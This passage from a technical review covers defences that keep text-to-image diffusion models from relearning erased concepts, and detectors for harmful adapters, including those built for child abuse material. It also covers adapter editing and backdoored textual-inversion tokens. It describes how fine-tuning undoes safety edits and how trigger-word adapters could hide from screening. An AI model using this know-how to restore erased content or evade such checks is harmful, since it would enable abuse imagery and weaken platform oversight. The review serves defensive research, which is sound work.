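Zheng and Yeh first tested whether LoRA could teach ESD models an erased object again. They used ten models, each with a different object erased. Before LoRA training, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3 per cent of pictures on average. After three passes through the training pictures, the average was 45.5 per cent for the ordinary ESD models and 2.2 per cent for the immunised ones. For parachutes, the rates were 91.0 and 0.0 per cent. Immunisation was least effective for churches, where the rates were 73.4 and 11.8 per cent.

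Immunisation also badly damaged the models' output for other objects. Before anyone personalised the models, it had already reduced the classifier's accuracy on the nine other objects from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent, and from 63.8 to 25.5 per cent on the model immunised against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this as a limitation. General damage doesn't explain the protection, however, because if LoRA's 45.5 per cent had fallen in the same proportion as the accuracy on other objects, it would still have been about 32 per cent.

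IMMA protected less well against nudity. After LoRA training on unsafe pictures, the ordinary ESD model produced about 60 per cent fewer nudity detections than unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the immunised model produced about 80 per cent fewer.

A separate experiment covered new subjects on a model with nothing erased. It used ten real objects, such as a chair and a motorbike, with four to six photographs of each. Zheng and Yeh compared the generated pictures with reference pictures and calculated how much similarity the user lost because of IMMA:

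$$\text{SGR}=\frac{s_{without}-s_{with}}{s_{without}}$$

The table gives the averages for two image models, DINO and CLIP.

| Technique | Similarity lost, DINO (%) | Similarity lost, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 36.6 | 9.1 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 27.7 | 6.6 |
| DreamBooth | 12.0 | 2.3 |

This order fits how each method affects the immunised weights. Textual inversion leaves them unchanged, LoRA adds to them, and DreamBooth can rewrite them. Two of the ten DreamBooth scores, for the chair and a lighthouse, were negative because DreamBooth had failed to learn those subjects even without IMMA. Without those two scores, DreamBooth's DINO average rises to 17.7 per cent, still the lowest of the three methods.

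Zheng and Yeh used a relative score to test whether users could still personalise the model with permitted subjects. They measured the similarity between pictures made with and without IMMA, once for permitted subjects and once for the blocked one, then divided the difference between the two similarities by the similarity for permitted subjects. The average scores using DINO were 47.2 per cent for textual inversion, 34.9 for DreamBooth with LoRA and 28.3 for DreamBooth. They conclude from the positive scores that IMMA doesn't hurt the personalisation of permitted subjects.

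The relative score can't support that conclusion. If the permitted subjects kept a similarity of 0.8 and the blocked subject 0.5, the score would be 37.5 per cent. If the permitted subjects fell to 0.5 and the blocked subject to 0.3, the score would be 40 per cent, although the permitted subjects had changed much more. A positive score shows only that the blocked subject changed more than the permitted ones.

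### Meta-Unlearning and ResAlign

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for relearning to concept erasure. The developer simulates a user fine-tuning the erased model on pictures of the erased concept, then adjusts the weights before release so that such fine-tuning leaves the model with a high error on those pictures and removes related harmless knowledge, an effect called self-destruction. For nudity, the model could lose the ability to draw skin or women. A separate erasure objective, such as ESD's, preserves the model for people who use it as released.

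Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the user's training loss on the forbidden pictures and $g_r$ the gradient on related harmless ones. For a short simulated step of size $\tau$, the quantity to minimise is approximately

$$-L_f+\tau\lVert g_f\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_f^{T}g_r,$$

where $L_f$ is the error on the forbidden pictures and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking the middle term makes the user's first steps small. The last term pushes the two gradients more than 90 degrees apart. If $g_f=(1,0)$, $g_r=(-0.5,1)$ and $\tau=0.1$, one step lowers the error on the forbidden pictures by about 0.1 and raises it on the harmless ones by about 0.05.

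The next table shows the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 models that were nude, before further training and after 300 steps on either nude or harmless pictures. The harmless pictures showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees.

| Erasure method | Before | After nude pictures | After harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.34 | 53.52 | 14.79 |
| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 0.00 | 38.03 | 4.23 |
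| SDD | 1.41 | 53.52 | 18.31 |
| SDD with Meta-Unlearning | 0.00 | 35.21 | 7.75 |
| UCE | 16.90 | 57.75 | 26.76 |
| UCE with Meta-Unlearning | 1.41 | 42.96 | 4.23 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 22.54 | 7.75 |
| RECE with Meta-Unlearning | 4.23 | 15.49 | 5.63 |

Meta-Unlearning works best when the later training is harmless. After training on the harmless pictures, UCE's score rose by about 10 points without Meta-Unlearning and by 3 with it. After training on the nude pictures, it rose by about 41 points in both cases, so the protected model's whole advantage came from its lower starting score. The protected model's score also doubled from 21.13 to 42.96 per cent between 200 and 300 steps, when the test ended, so Meta-Unlearning seems to delay the rise rather than prevent it. All the scores are multiples of 1/142, which suggests 142 test pictures, so small differences mean little.

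Simulating five training steps instead of one didn't help. After later training, the nudity score of an ESD-u model was 32.39 per cent with five simulated steps and 26.76 per cent with one.

For permitted uses, image quality before further training changed little. FID worsened from 17.59 to 19.20 for UCE and improved for two of the six versions tested. Gao and colleagues claim that harmless fine-tuning still works, but they support this with example pictures, not scores. They also don't test subjects close to the boundary of what is permitted, such as swimwear, where the self-destruction might affect a legitimate user. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, starts from the related idea that networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones.

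*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* presents ResAlign, a method meant to keep ordinary users' harmless training from weakening a safety edit. ResAlign treats the user's training as an implicit optimisation problem, which generally means describing the fine-tuned weights by a condition they satisfy, such as fitting the new pictures while staying close to the released weights. The developer can then estimate how a change to the released weights would affect the outcome without replaying every training step.

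### Defences that don't simulate a user

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, keep two alternating levels but use the inner one for preservation. One kind of step trains the whole denoiser on safe pictures in the ordinary way. The other changes the cross-attention layers to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_m,c_m,t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\big]+\beta\sum_j\text{MSE}(z_j,\xi_j),$$

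where $x_m$ and $c_m$ are pictures and captions of the blocked concept. The left-hand term raises the model's error on them. The sum pushes each layer's activity, $z_j$, towards random noise $\xi_j$ with the same mean and variance. Abdalla and colleagues add it because a model can produce the wrong output while its inner layers still carry information about the concept, and later training could use that information.

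The GIFT paper tests its method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports most results as graphs. Across 26 objects, DreamBooth learned the blocked object less well on a model protected by GIFT than on an unprotected one, though generally better than on one protected by IMMA. It learned permitted objects about as well as on the unprotected model.

An ESD model began to reproduce Van Gogh's style within 100 training steps, while the GIFT model resisted until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model produced near copies of the training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject, a cat. The user already has those pictures, but an artist may object to near copies as much as to new work in the same style.

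Even after up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content, the GIFT model still produced noisy or failed pictures. Training it for an extra 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt before release improved its handling of safe subjects and also made it more resistant. Harmless training had the opposite effect on erased models in the resurgence experiments, and Abdalla and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

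Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, harden a model after erasure without simulating any later training. The developer names a few concepts that resemble the erased one. For golf balls, these included ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs. The method records what enters each layer while the model processes prompts for these lookalikes, and finds the main directions $M$ of those inputs. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, with ESD's loss for ESD models and the ordinary training loss for UCE and Receler, but removes part of every gradient $g$:

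$$g'=g-gP,\qquad P=MM^{T}$$

If a layer has two inputs and the lookalikes use only the first, the gradient's first component is set to zero. A gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), so the update doesn't change the layer's response to the lookalikes.

The algebra guarantees that hardening leaves the responses along the chosen directions unchanged. Aladawi and colleagues claim the projection also guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. But it applies only to the developer's 100 steps and isn't part of the released model, so a user's training would apply the whole gradient (3, 4). Only the tests can show whether hardening protects against later training.

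Those tests follow George and colleagues and train each model on ten subjects in turn, with checkpoints numbered from 0 to 9. The results depended on the erasure method and the concept:

| Erased model | Return without hardening | Return with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh's style | Checkpoint 6 | None |
| ESD-u, golf ball | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 4 |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 4 |

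Lookalikes worked better than related objects. When the team used other sports balls instead, golf balls returned at checkpoint 2.

The hardened model's Van Gogh result peaked at 28.6 per cent, down from 71.4 and close to the classifier threshold of 30 per cent. These peaks would fit a test of 21 pictures, with 6 and 15 in his style respectively. If the test did use 21 pictures, one more in his style would have put the hardened model over the threshold.

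The starting points also vary between studies. George and colleagues found golf balls in 1 per cent of UCE's pictures before further training, while Aladawi and colleagues found them in 80 per cent and attribute the difference to settings and text formats. Hardening didn't help the model in the second study because the erasure hadn't worked in the first place.

### A safety adapter that comes off during training

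*Safety Alignment Backfires* takes a different approach, which it calls Modular LoRA. The developer puts the safety change in its own adapter, $\Delta W_{safe}$, and leaves the base weights $W_0$ alone. Whoever fine-tunes the model detaches this adapter, trains a new one, $\Delta W_{ft}$, on the base weights, and then uses both:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{safe}+\Delta W_{ft}$$

Suppose a weight of 1.0 fits the user's pictures best, and the safety adapter lowers it to 0.2. If a new adapter is trained on those pictures with the safety adapter attached, it can improve the fit by learning a change of +0.8, which cancels the protection. If the safety adapter is detached during training, the weight is already 1.0, so the new adapter learns no change. The weight then returns to 0.2 when the safety adapter is reattached.

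An experiment with DreamBooth and five pictures of sneakers supports this explanation. The team trained one DreamBooth adapter with the safety adapter attached and another with it detached, then ran each on the original model without the safety adapter. The one trained with the safety adapter attached produced harmful pictures in 62 per cent of cases, against 32 per cent for the other. It had apparently learned to counteract the safety adapter, even though its training pictures showed only sneakers.

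In the main tests, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of anime-style pictures, which they had checked for exposed bodies. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exposed body parts before fine-tuning and the average percentage afterwards.

| Safety method | Safety and fine-tuning on full weights | Safety adapter left attached | Safety adapter detached and reattached |
|---|---|---|---|
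| ESD | 11.5 → 27.4 | 4.5 → 17.1 | 4.5 → 6.1 |
| SDD | 4.3 → 24.8 | 3.7 → 29.1 | 3.7 → 1.8 |

The experiment also applied the same fine-tuning to the unedited model, a control that SPQR lacks. The figure fell from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent, so the rises in the table come from lost safety and not from a general effect of the training. The modular method's advantage was smaller for the broader category of harmful content. Q16 flagged 41.4 per cent of pictures from ESD with an adapter before fine-tuning, 66.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the adapter attached, and 48.7 per cent after fine-tuning with the modular method.

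The effect on permitted personalisation was negligible. DINO similarity to the user's subject after DreamBooth was 0.492 with the modular method and 0.479 with the full-weight version.

All of this works only if whoever trains the model cooperates. A hosted fine-tuning service can detach and reattach the adapter itself, so customers never handle the unprotected weights. A developer who releases a model for download would have to supply those weights and rely on each user to reattach the adapter. *Safety Alignment Backfires* acknowledges that it is hard to make people with access to the weights follow a procedure. The main tests used harmless or borderline pictures, so a service would still need to check what customers upload.

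### Learned tokens, unfamiliar techniques and outside tests

Defences against weight training may do little against attacks that search for new inputs. Gao and colleagues ran the adversarial prompting tool UnlearnDiffAtk on RECE models, and it succeeded in 64.79 per cent of cases without Meta-Unlearning and 62.68 per cent with it. They report no test with learned tokens, and GIFT's main experiments use only DreamBooth and LoRA. IMMA's tests include learned tokens, but for new subjects on a model with nothing erased. Those tests therefore don't show whether immunisation would lower the white-box scores in M-ErasureBench, where users learn tokens for erased objects.

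A developer also can't know which technique a user will choose. Zheng and Yeh immunised models against DreamBooth and tested them with textual inversion, then did the same with the techniques swapped, and the protection carried over both ways. Abdalla and colleagues show that GIFT, which isn't tailored to any particular technique, also resisted a LoRA adapter. The evidence for both results consists of example pictures.

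Covering many concepts is harder. IMMA and GIFT need pictures of whatever they block, and both papers concentrate on one concept at a time. When Zheng and Yeh immunised a model against a castle, a chair and a guitar in succession, it resisted tokens for all three, but they warn that this may harm other subjects more than immunising against a single concept does. A developer could perhaps protect a few well-known artists this way, but not every private person whose photographs a user might have.

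Abdalla and colleagues tested IMMA and confirmed that it blocks relearning, since immunised models kept producing noise when trained on an artist's style. But they also found that it badly reduced the models' ability to learn permitted subjects, contrary to what Zheng and Yeh concluded from their relative score. When they combined IMMA with ESD for sexual content, it neither blocked the unsafe pictures nor preserved safe learning. Abdalla and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and much of their evidence consists of selected pictures, but the damage they found is consistent with the drop from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent in IMMA's own tests.

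Aladawi and colleagues compared their method with Meta-Unlearning and concluded that the better choice depends on how the model encodes the concept. Their method needed about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, while Meta-Unlearning needed roughly 2 hours and more than 40 GB. The main SPQR ranking by Alam and colleagues tests eleven methods on the same data, but it includes none of the defences described here.

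## Screening and editing shared tokens and adapters

The developer of a base model can build protection into it, but sees few of the tokens and adapters that people later make for it. Hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face do see them, because users upload them there for others to download, and so do companies that train adapters for customers. These operators can refuse harmful files, which guards against the people who make them. They can also restrict what a harmless file will do, which protects its maker from strangers who download it. For example, someone who shares an adapter of their own face may not want others to make violent or sexual pictures with it.

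### What an operator can inspect

| Evidence | Who has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | A service that trains the adapter; a host only if the uploader supplies them | Matching against databases of known images misses new ones |
| Descriptions, tags and training records | A host, if they come with the file | The uploader writes them or can alter them |
| The uploaded file | Hosts and services | A person can't tell from the numbers what the file does |
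| Generated pictures | Anyone who runs the model with the file | They depend on the prompts tried, and making them can be illegal |

Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) that public hosts typically screen adapters by checking descriptions, tags, user reports and generated pictures. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

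The file host Civitai applied a form of concept erasure to its own online generator to stop it producing child abuse material, but relied on users and outside bodies to report harmful files (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*, citing a 2024 Civitai post). The erasure doesn't affect files that people download and run at home.

Testing an adapter by generating pictures is slow, because the tester has to guess which prompts will reveal a hidden use. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that trying to generate child abuse material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose, so testing an adapter for this use may be a crime. They also cite NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which received 67,000 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

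Africa and colleagues collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image-generation adapters from one large, unnamed host to find out how much descriptions reveal. About 21 per cent were made with training software that stores a detailed record in the file, including the learning rate, the training data and how often each caption occurred. Another 45 per cent were made with software that stores little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

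The team searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs of adapters built to look harmless until someone types a secret word. In 12.4 per cent of the records, the adapter had a rare trigger word, and in 1.6 per cent it had been trained with extra pictures to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Only 22 adapters had both features. Even those may be harmless, because both features are ordinary in DreamBooth training. An uploader could also edit or delete a record to hide the signs.

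Most of the experiments on learned tokens, resurgence and immunisation used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, but only 4.0 per cent of the surveyed adapters with a known base model were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. FLUX accounted for 68.7 per cent and SDXL for 18.5 per cent.

### What an adapter adds to the model

Since descriptions are unreliable and test pictures may be illegal, Africa and colleagues looked for evidence in the adapter's own numbers. An adapter adds the matrix $\Delta W=BA$ to a layer. In the simplest case, it responds to one cue in the layer's input by adding one thing to the output:

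$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{T},\qquad \Delta W\,x=\gamma\,(a^{T}x)\,w$$

The vector $a$ is the cue, which might come from a trigger word, and $a^Tx$ measures how strongly the input $x$ contains it. The vector $w$ is what the adapter adds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $w=(3,4)$, $a=(1,0)$ and $\gamma=1$,

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W\begin{pmatrix}2\\7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\8\end{pmatrix}.$$

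This adapter can add only a multiple of (3, 4), whatever the input. Dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Making the adapter ten times stronger or replacing the cue with (0, 1) changes the matrix but not the direction.

Real adapters add several things at once. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts of the same simple form, ordered by size:

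$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each $v_i$ is an input cue and each $u_i$ is the output direction that goes with it. The leading left singular vector, $u_1$, is therefore the direction of the adapter's strongest change. If a dominant part of size $s$ comes with a remainder of size $\varepsilon$, smaller than $s$, the angle between $u_1$ and the dominant part's own direction satisfies

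$$\sin\angle\le\frac{\varepsilon}{s-\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the main part has size 5. A remainder of size 0.5 could turn the direction by at most about 6 degrees.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector takes $u_1$ from 16 of the matrices that produce the values in cross-attention, which help determine what a concept looks like. It joins these vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers, which it passes to a simple classifier. The detector needs no prompt and generates no pictures, and it runs on an ordinary processor because it never loads the image model.

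### Tests on harmless stand-ins

The institute's team trained only harmless adapters and used the apparent age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in for one part of the target. Their age test covered 300 adapters, each trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random so that the classifier couldn't use these to tell the groups apart.

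The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The average across the three age groups was 0.993 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Separately trained detectors scored 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell.

A wider test used 957 adapters in seven subject categories: faces sorted by age, groups of related species, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The average AUROC was 0.976. In a comparison of features on the same adapters, $u_1$, which represents what the adapter adds, scored 0.979, compared with 0.822 for the input cue $v_1$ and 0.850 for the size of the update in each layer.

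But each of the seven categories came from its own data set, so a classifier could do well by recognising the data set instead of the subject. Africa and colleagues checked this using bird pictures from two sources. A bird detector trained on both scored 0.957. When they trained it on one source and tested it on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which source they trained it on. The detector does recognise birds, but part of the higher score seems to come from recognising the source of the pictures.

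The age test partly avoids this problem because all three groups came from the same collection of faces. But it doesn't show how well the detector would work on faces from other collections, and the bird result suggests its score would fall.

A host would mostly receive adapters that have nothing to do with age, so the team also ran the age detector on 627 harmless adapters for other subjects. They defined a confident error as a probability above 0.7 for any one age group, and found none. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 of an even split. An SDXL version also made no confident errors on 627 adapters.

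With no errors in 627 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ when $n$ independent cases produce no errors. At that rate, there would be about 300 confident errors in a population the size of the survey. The rule also assumes that uploaded adapters resemble the tested ones, but a real host also receives adapters for cartoon characters, youthful-looking adults and mixtures of subjects.

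The detector also gave no confident answer for 100 adapters trained on people's faces without age labels. Africa and colleagues count this as proper caution, but it may also be a weakness, because people without an age label still look a certain age. If some of those adapters had learned only adult faces, a detector that worked on faces in general would have classed them as adult.

Some tests covered deliberate concealment. The team trained 60 adapters that reproduced the age group only after a trigger word. The average AUROC for these was 0.83, with 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to the accuracy of a three-way guess. The chance level for an AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than the paper's comparison suggests. Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them at lower precision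 had little effect, and the age score never fell below 0.971. Two other evasion methods worked moderately well, and Africa and colleagues withheld the details to avoid helping abusers.

A host needs to detect sexual content as well as apparent age. Even a perfect age detector would flag an adapter that a parent trained on family photographs or an illustrator trained on drawings for children's books. Africa and colleagues say that good results on harmless stand-ins don't guarantee that the method will recognise adapters that combine a young apparent age with sexual content.

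The method also examines only the denoiser. Of the adapters with detailed records, 49.5 per cent had trained the text encoder, which the team didn't test, so a host would need another check for that part. Each base model needs its own detector. Training one is practical for popular base models, since performance on the subject benchmark levelled off at about 80 training adapters per category, but a host that supports many base models would have to repeat the work for each.

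### Reading the network's response to noise

*Evaluation without Generation* describes a different check, and its team did test real abuse adapters. Vinith Suriyakumar, who also led the study of celebrities returning after harmless fine-tuning, worked with colleagues from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn. Their method, Gaussian probing, loads an adapter into its base model, starts from random noise and runs the usual denoising steps. It records activity at chosen places inside the network and never decodes a picture. The average over $m$ noise samples and $T$ steps becomes the adapter's profile:

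$$\Phi=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$$

Here $\nu_j$ is a noise sample and $H^{(t)}$ is the recorded activity at step $t$. A classifier then learns to distinguish the profiles of harmful and harmless adapters. The idea is that an adapter trained on one kind of picture shifts the network's activity even without a prompt.

For each of three base models, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on adult sexual content and 1,000 on ordinary pictures. They then tested whether their classifiers detected sexual content or only differences between data sets. A classifier that detects content should separate sexual from ordinary adapters, but not adapters trained on two different ordinary data sets. Gaussian probing met this test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, while a classifier that used the raw weights could distinguish almost any two data sets. On SDXL,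 probing appeared to use both content and other differences between data sets.

In a further test with about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, adapters for sexual content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others. Detection from raw weights reached an AUROC of 0.920, apparently in large part because of differences in size. When the team rescaled the test adapters to remove those differences, that score fell to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

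The main test used adapters specialised for child abuse material: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorised bodies kept these adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The comparison set was about 1,000 adapters from Civitai, some with adult sexual content and some without. The classifier recognised every abuse adapter on all three base models.

Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could, despite the perfect results, be as high as 15 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8 per cent for SDXL and 4 per cent for FLUX, at 95 per cent confidence. These limits assume that the cases are independent. Adapters by the same maker would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

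The false alarms may be harder for a host to handle. On FLUX, the classifier wrongly labelled 4.21 per cent of non-sexual adapters as abuse adapters, compared with under 1 per cent on the other two models. Part of the difference may be because computing and security constraints limited the team to 4 noise samples per adapter for FLUX, instead of 512. Suppose a host receives 10,000 FLUX adapters, of which 10 produce child abuse images and the rest are non-sexual. At that rate, it would flag the 10 along with about 420 harmless ones. Its staff couldn't check doubtful cases by generating images, so they would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history.

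About 2 to 4 per cent of the adult-content adapters also received the abuse label. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been trained on abuse material, in which case the label would be correct.

If the harmful adapters shared a source or training tool, the classifier could also have learned to recognise that instead of the abuse content. All the harmless adapters came from Civitai, but the paper withholds the source of the harmful ones to avoid helping anyone find them. The earlier tests make this problem less likely for adult content but can't rule it out for a set of 18 files. The team presents the results as evidence that the groups can be separated under these conditions, not as a forecast of near-perfect detection in use.

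Africa and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own harmless adapters:

| Test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (AUROC) | Leading direction $u_1$ | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Groups of species | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Their version of Gaussian probing recorded activity at only one place, in the middle of the network. Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that the method works better when it combines activity from several places, so its scores in the table may be too low. Averaging the two methods' predictions on the seven subjects raised the score to at least 0.993, which suggests that the methods pick up partly different information.

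Probing also takes far more computation than $u_1$. The institute's version used 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps, or 30,720 runs of the denoiser for one adapter. Probing all 63,288 adapters in the survey this way would take almost two billion runs, while $u_1$ takes only some matrix algebra. A host could use $u_1$ on every upload and probe only the adapters that look suspicious. Probing can also cover changes to the text encoder, which Suriyakumar and colleagues found essential for detecting Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters that alter only that component. They expect that some organisations may start to use their method in partnership with Thorn.

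Neither check is designed for learned tokens. A token is a vector, so it has no matrix $BA$ to decompose, and a probe that runs without a prompt never uses the token.

### Editing an adapter before release

Screening can't protect the owner of a harmless adapter from a stranger who wants to use it to harm them. In *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the owner names the concepts that nobody should combine with the adapter, and the host edits the file before publishing it. Chen and colleagues report that they could misuse adapters of public figures on Civitai's own online generator, despite the site's rules.

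LoRAShield resembles UCE but changes the adapter instead of the base model. For each key and value matrix $W$ in cross-attention, it replaces the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with a new one, $\widehat{\Delta W}$, that minimises

$$\big\lVert(W+\widehat{\Delta W})\,c_t-(W+\Delta W)\,c\big\rVert_2^2+\eta\,\big\lVert\widehat{\Delta W}-\Delta W\big\rVert_2^2.$$

The vector $c_t$ is the text embedding of the unwanted concept and $c$ is that of a safe substitute. The left-hand term makes the unwanted word produce what the substitute would have produced with the original adapter. The other term keeps the update close to the original, so the adapter can still generate the owner's subject. A language model supplies five synonyms of the unwanted word and five opposites to serve as substitutes. The host doesn't need the owner's pictures to make this edit.

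A two-number example shows what such an edit does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, the unwanted word (1, 0) and the substitute (0, 1). With a very small penalty $\eta$, the edit is almost exactly

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\widehat{\Delta W}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the edited adapter, both words produce (0, 1.5), because the −1 cancels the base model's response to the unwanted word. The base model hasn't changed, so unloading the adapter makes the concept available again. But unloading it also removes the model's ability to generate the owner's face, and the protection only has to prevent the face and the concept from being generated together.

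The original update in the example has rank 1 and the edited one has rank 2. To keep the file's size and format, LoRAShield restores the original rank by dropping the smallest parts of the edited update, which loses some precision. Chen and colleagues trained their test adapters at rank 128 and found that the loss made little difference. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, only 1.7 per cent of adapters with a known rank had rank 128, while 47.4 per cent had rank 16. Lower-rank adapters leave less room for an edit, so they would be a harder test.

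Chen and colleagues erased nudity from two style adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular models derived from it. The table gives NudeNet's nudity scores before and after editing.

| Base model | 3D-rendering style | Pixel-art style |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 0.63 → 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.74 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.09 |

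For adapters of a cat and of Donald Trump, Chen and colleagues erased blood instead. This evidence is weaker because it relies on the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the unwanted concept, which fell only from 14.08 to 12.70 with the Trump adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They say that CLIP is not sensitive to local changes in a picture. They tested the case that best fits their purpose, sexual pictures of a real person, only once, with an actress's adapter from Civitai, and they give no score for it.

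After editing, pictures from harmless prompts matched their prompts about as well as before. The paper also states that editing changed the pictures less than a new random starting point did. This holds by FID for nine of the twelve combinations of adapter and base model, the exceptions being the cat adapter on all three base models.

Downloaders often load several adapters at once, so Chen and colleagues combined an edited style adapter with five others from Civitai. The nudity score never rose above 0.08. However, four of the five also sharply reduced the unedited adapter's score, to between 0.06 and 0.22, so they hardly tested the protection. Only the fifth, which adjusts clothing, was a real challenge. With it, the unedited adapter scored 0.70 and the edited one 0.08. The edited adapter also scored much lower for nudity than the original against several collections of adversarial prompts.

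Editing an adapter takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of graphics memory. At that speed, one graphics processor would need just over ten days to edit as many adapters as the survey covered. Much of the effect seems to come from the basic edit. In one test, the nudity score was 0.02 with the basic edit alone and 0.00 with the synonyms and extra robustness training added.

LoRAShield limits what downloaders can do with an adapter, but the owner must request the edit and the host must make it. An uploader who made an adapter for abuse would never request the edit, although a host could impose one on every file. The protection also assumes that the unedited file stays private and that the downloader wants good pictures of the owner's subject. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining the edited adapter, because they expect retraining to make its pictures of the subject worse. They acknowledge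 that a determined person with enough computing power could train a replacement, and they aim mainly to make casual misuse harder.

### Censorship inside a learned token

A learned token has no added matrices to edit, but its maker can build a restriction into the vector. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* with a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular input. In their main example, a token for the Eiffel Tower works normally unless the prompt also contains "on fire", in which case the model draws a red teapot.

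To the usual loss for the token's vector $v$, Wu and colleagues add a term for each forbidden word $k_i$:

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y_v))\big\rVert_2^2\Big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)},t,\tau_\theta(y_v\oplus k_i))\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual one, with the noisy latent $z_t$ taken from a picture of the tower. In the sum, $y_v\oplus k_i$ is a caption that contains both the token and a forbidden word, and $z_t^{(i)}$ comes from an unrelated picture such as the teapot. Training fits a single vector to both the left-hand term and the sum. Computing every term at each step would be slow for a long list of forbidden words, so in practice each step uses either an ordinary example or a forbidden one, chosen at random.

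The team tested four tokens on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one forbidden word or phrase, covering deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content. People inspected the pictures from forbidden prompts and counted those that did not show what the prompt asked for. The share was 99 per cent for one censored token and 100 per cent for the other three, compared with 2 to 23 per cent for ordinary tokens. Likeness to the subject under harmless prompts fell slightly, with CLIP similarity for the Eiffel Tower dropping from 0.638 to 0.611.

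The restriction held wherever the forbidden phrase appeared in the prompt, and the word "fire" alone triggered it in 99.5 per cent of cases. Random changes to the token never reduced the protection below about 93 per cent, and larger changes also damaged the subject.

One vector can't hold many restrictions. With a list of three terms, "on fire", "burning" and "nazi", the success rate was still 99 per cent. However, some of the substitute pictures began to merge, so that an alarm clock came out shaped like the teapot. Longer lists degraded the token in ordinary use. Using several vectors for one token lets it hold more restrictions.

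This first version reliably covered only the listed words. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version presented at the security conference NDSS, reports that the censorship also works for synonyms, such as "fiery" for "on fire", and for several sensitive words at once. The restrictions still start from a list of words, and the objective doesn't specify what should happen if the unwanted content comes from another learned token or an adapter.

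Like LoRAShield, this method limits what people can generate when they download the file and run it on an unprotected model. It requires more from the maker, who has to anticipate the misuse and build in the restriction while training the token on the original pictures. A host that receives a finished token can't add the restriction, and Wu and colleagues leave a method that works without the pictures to future research.

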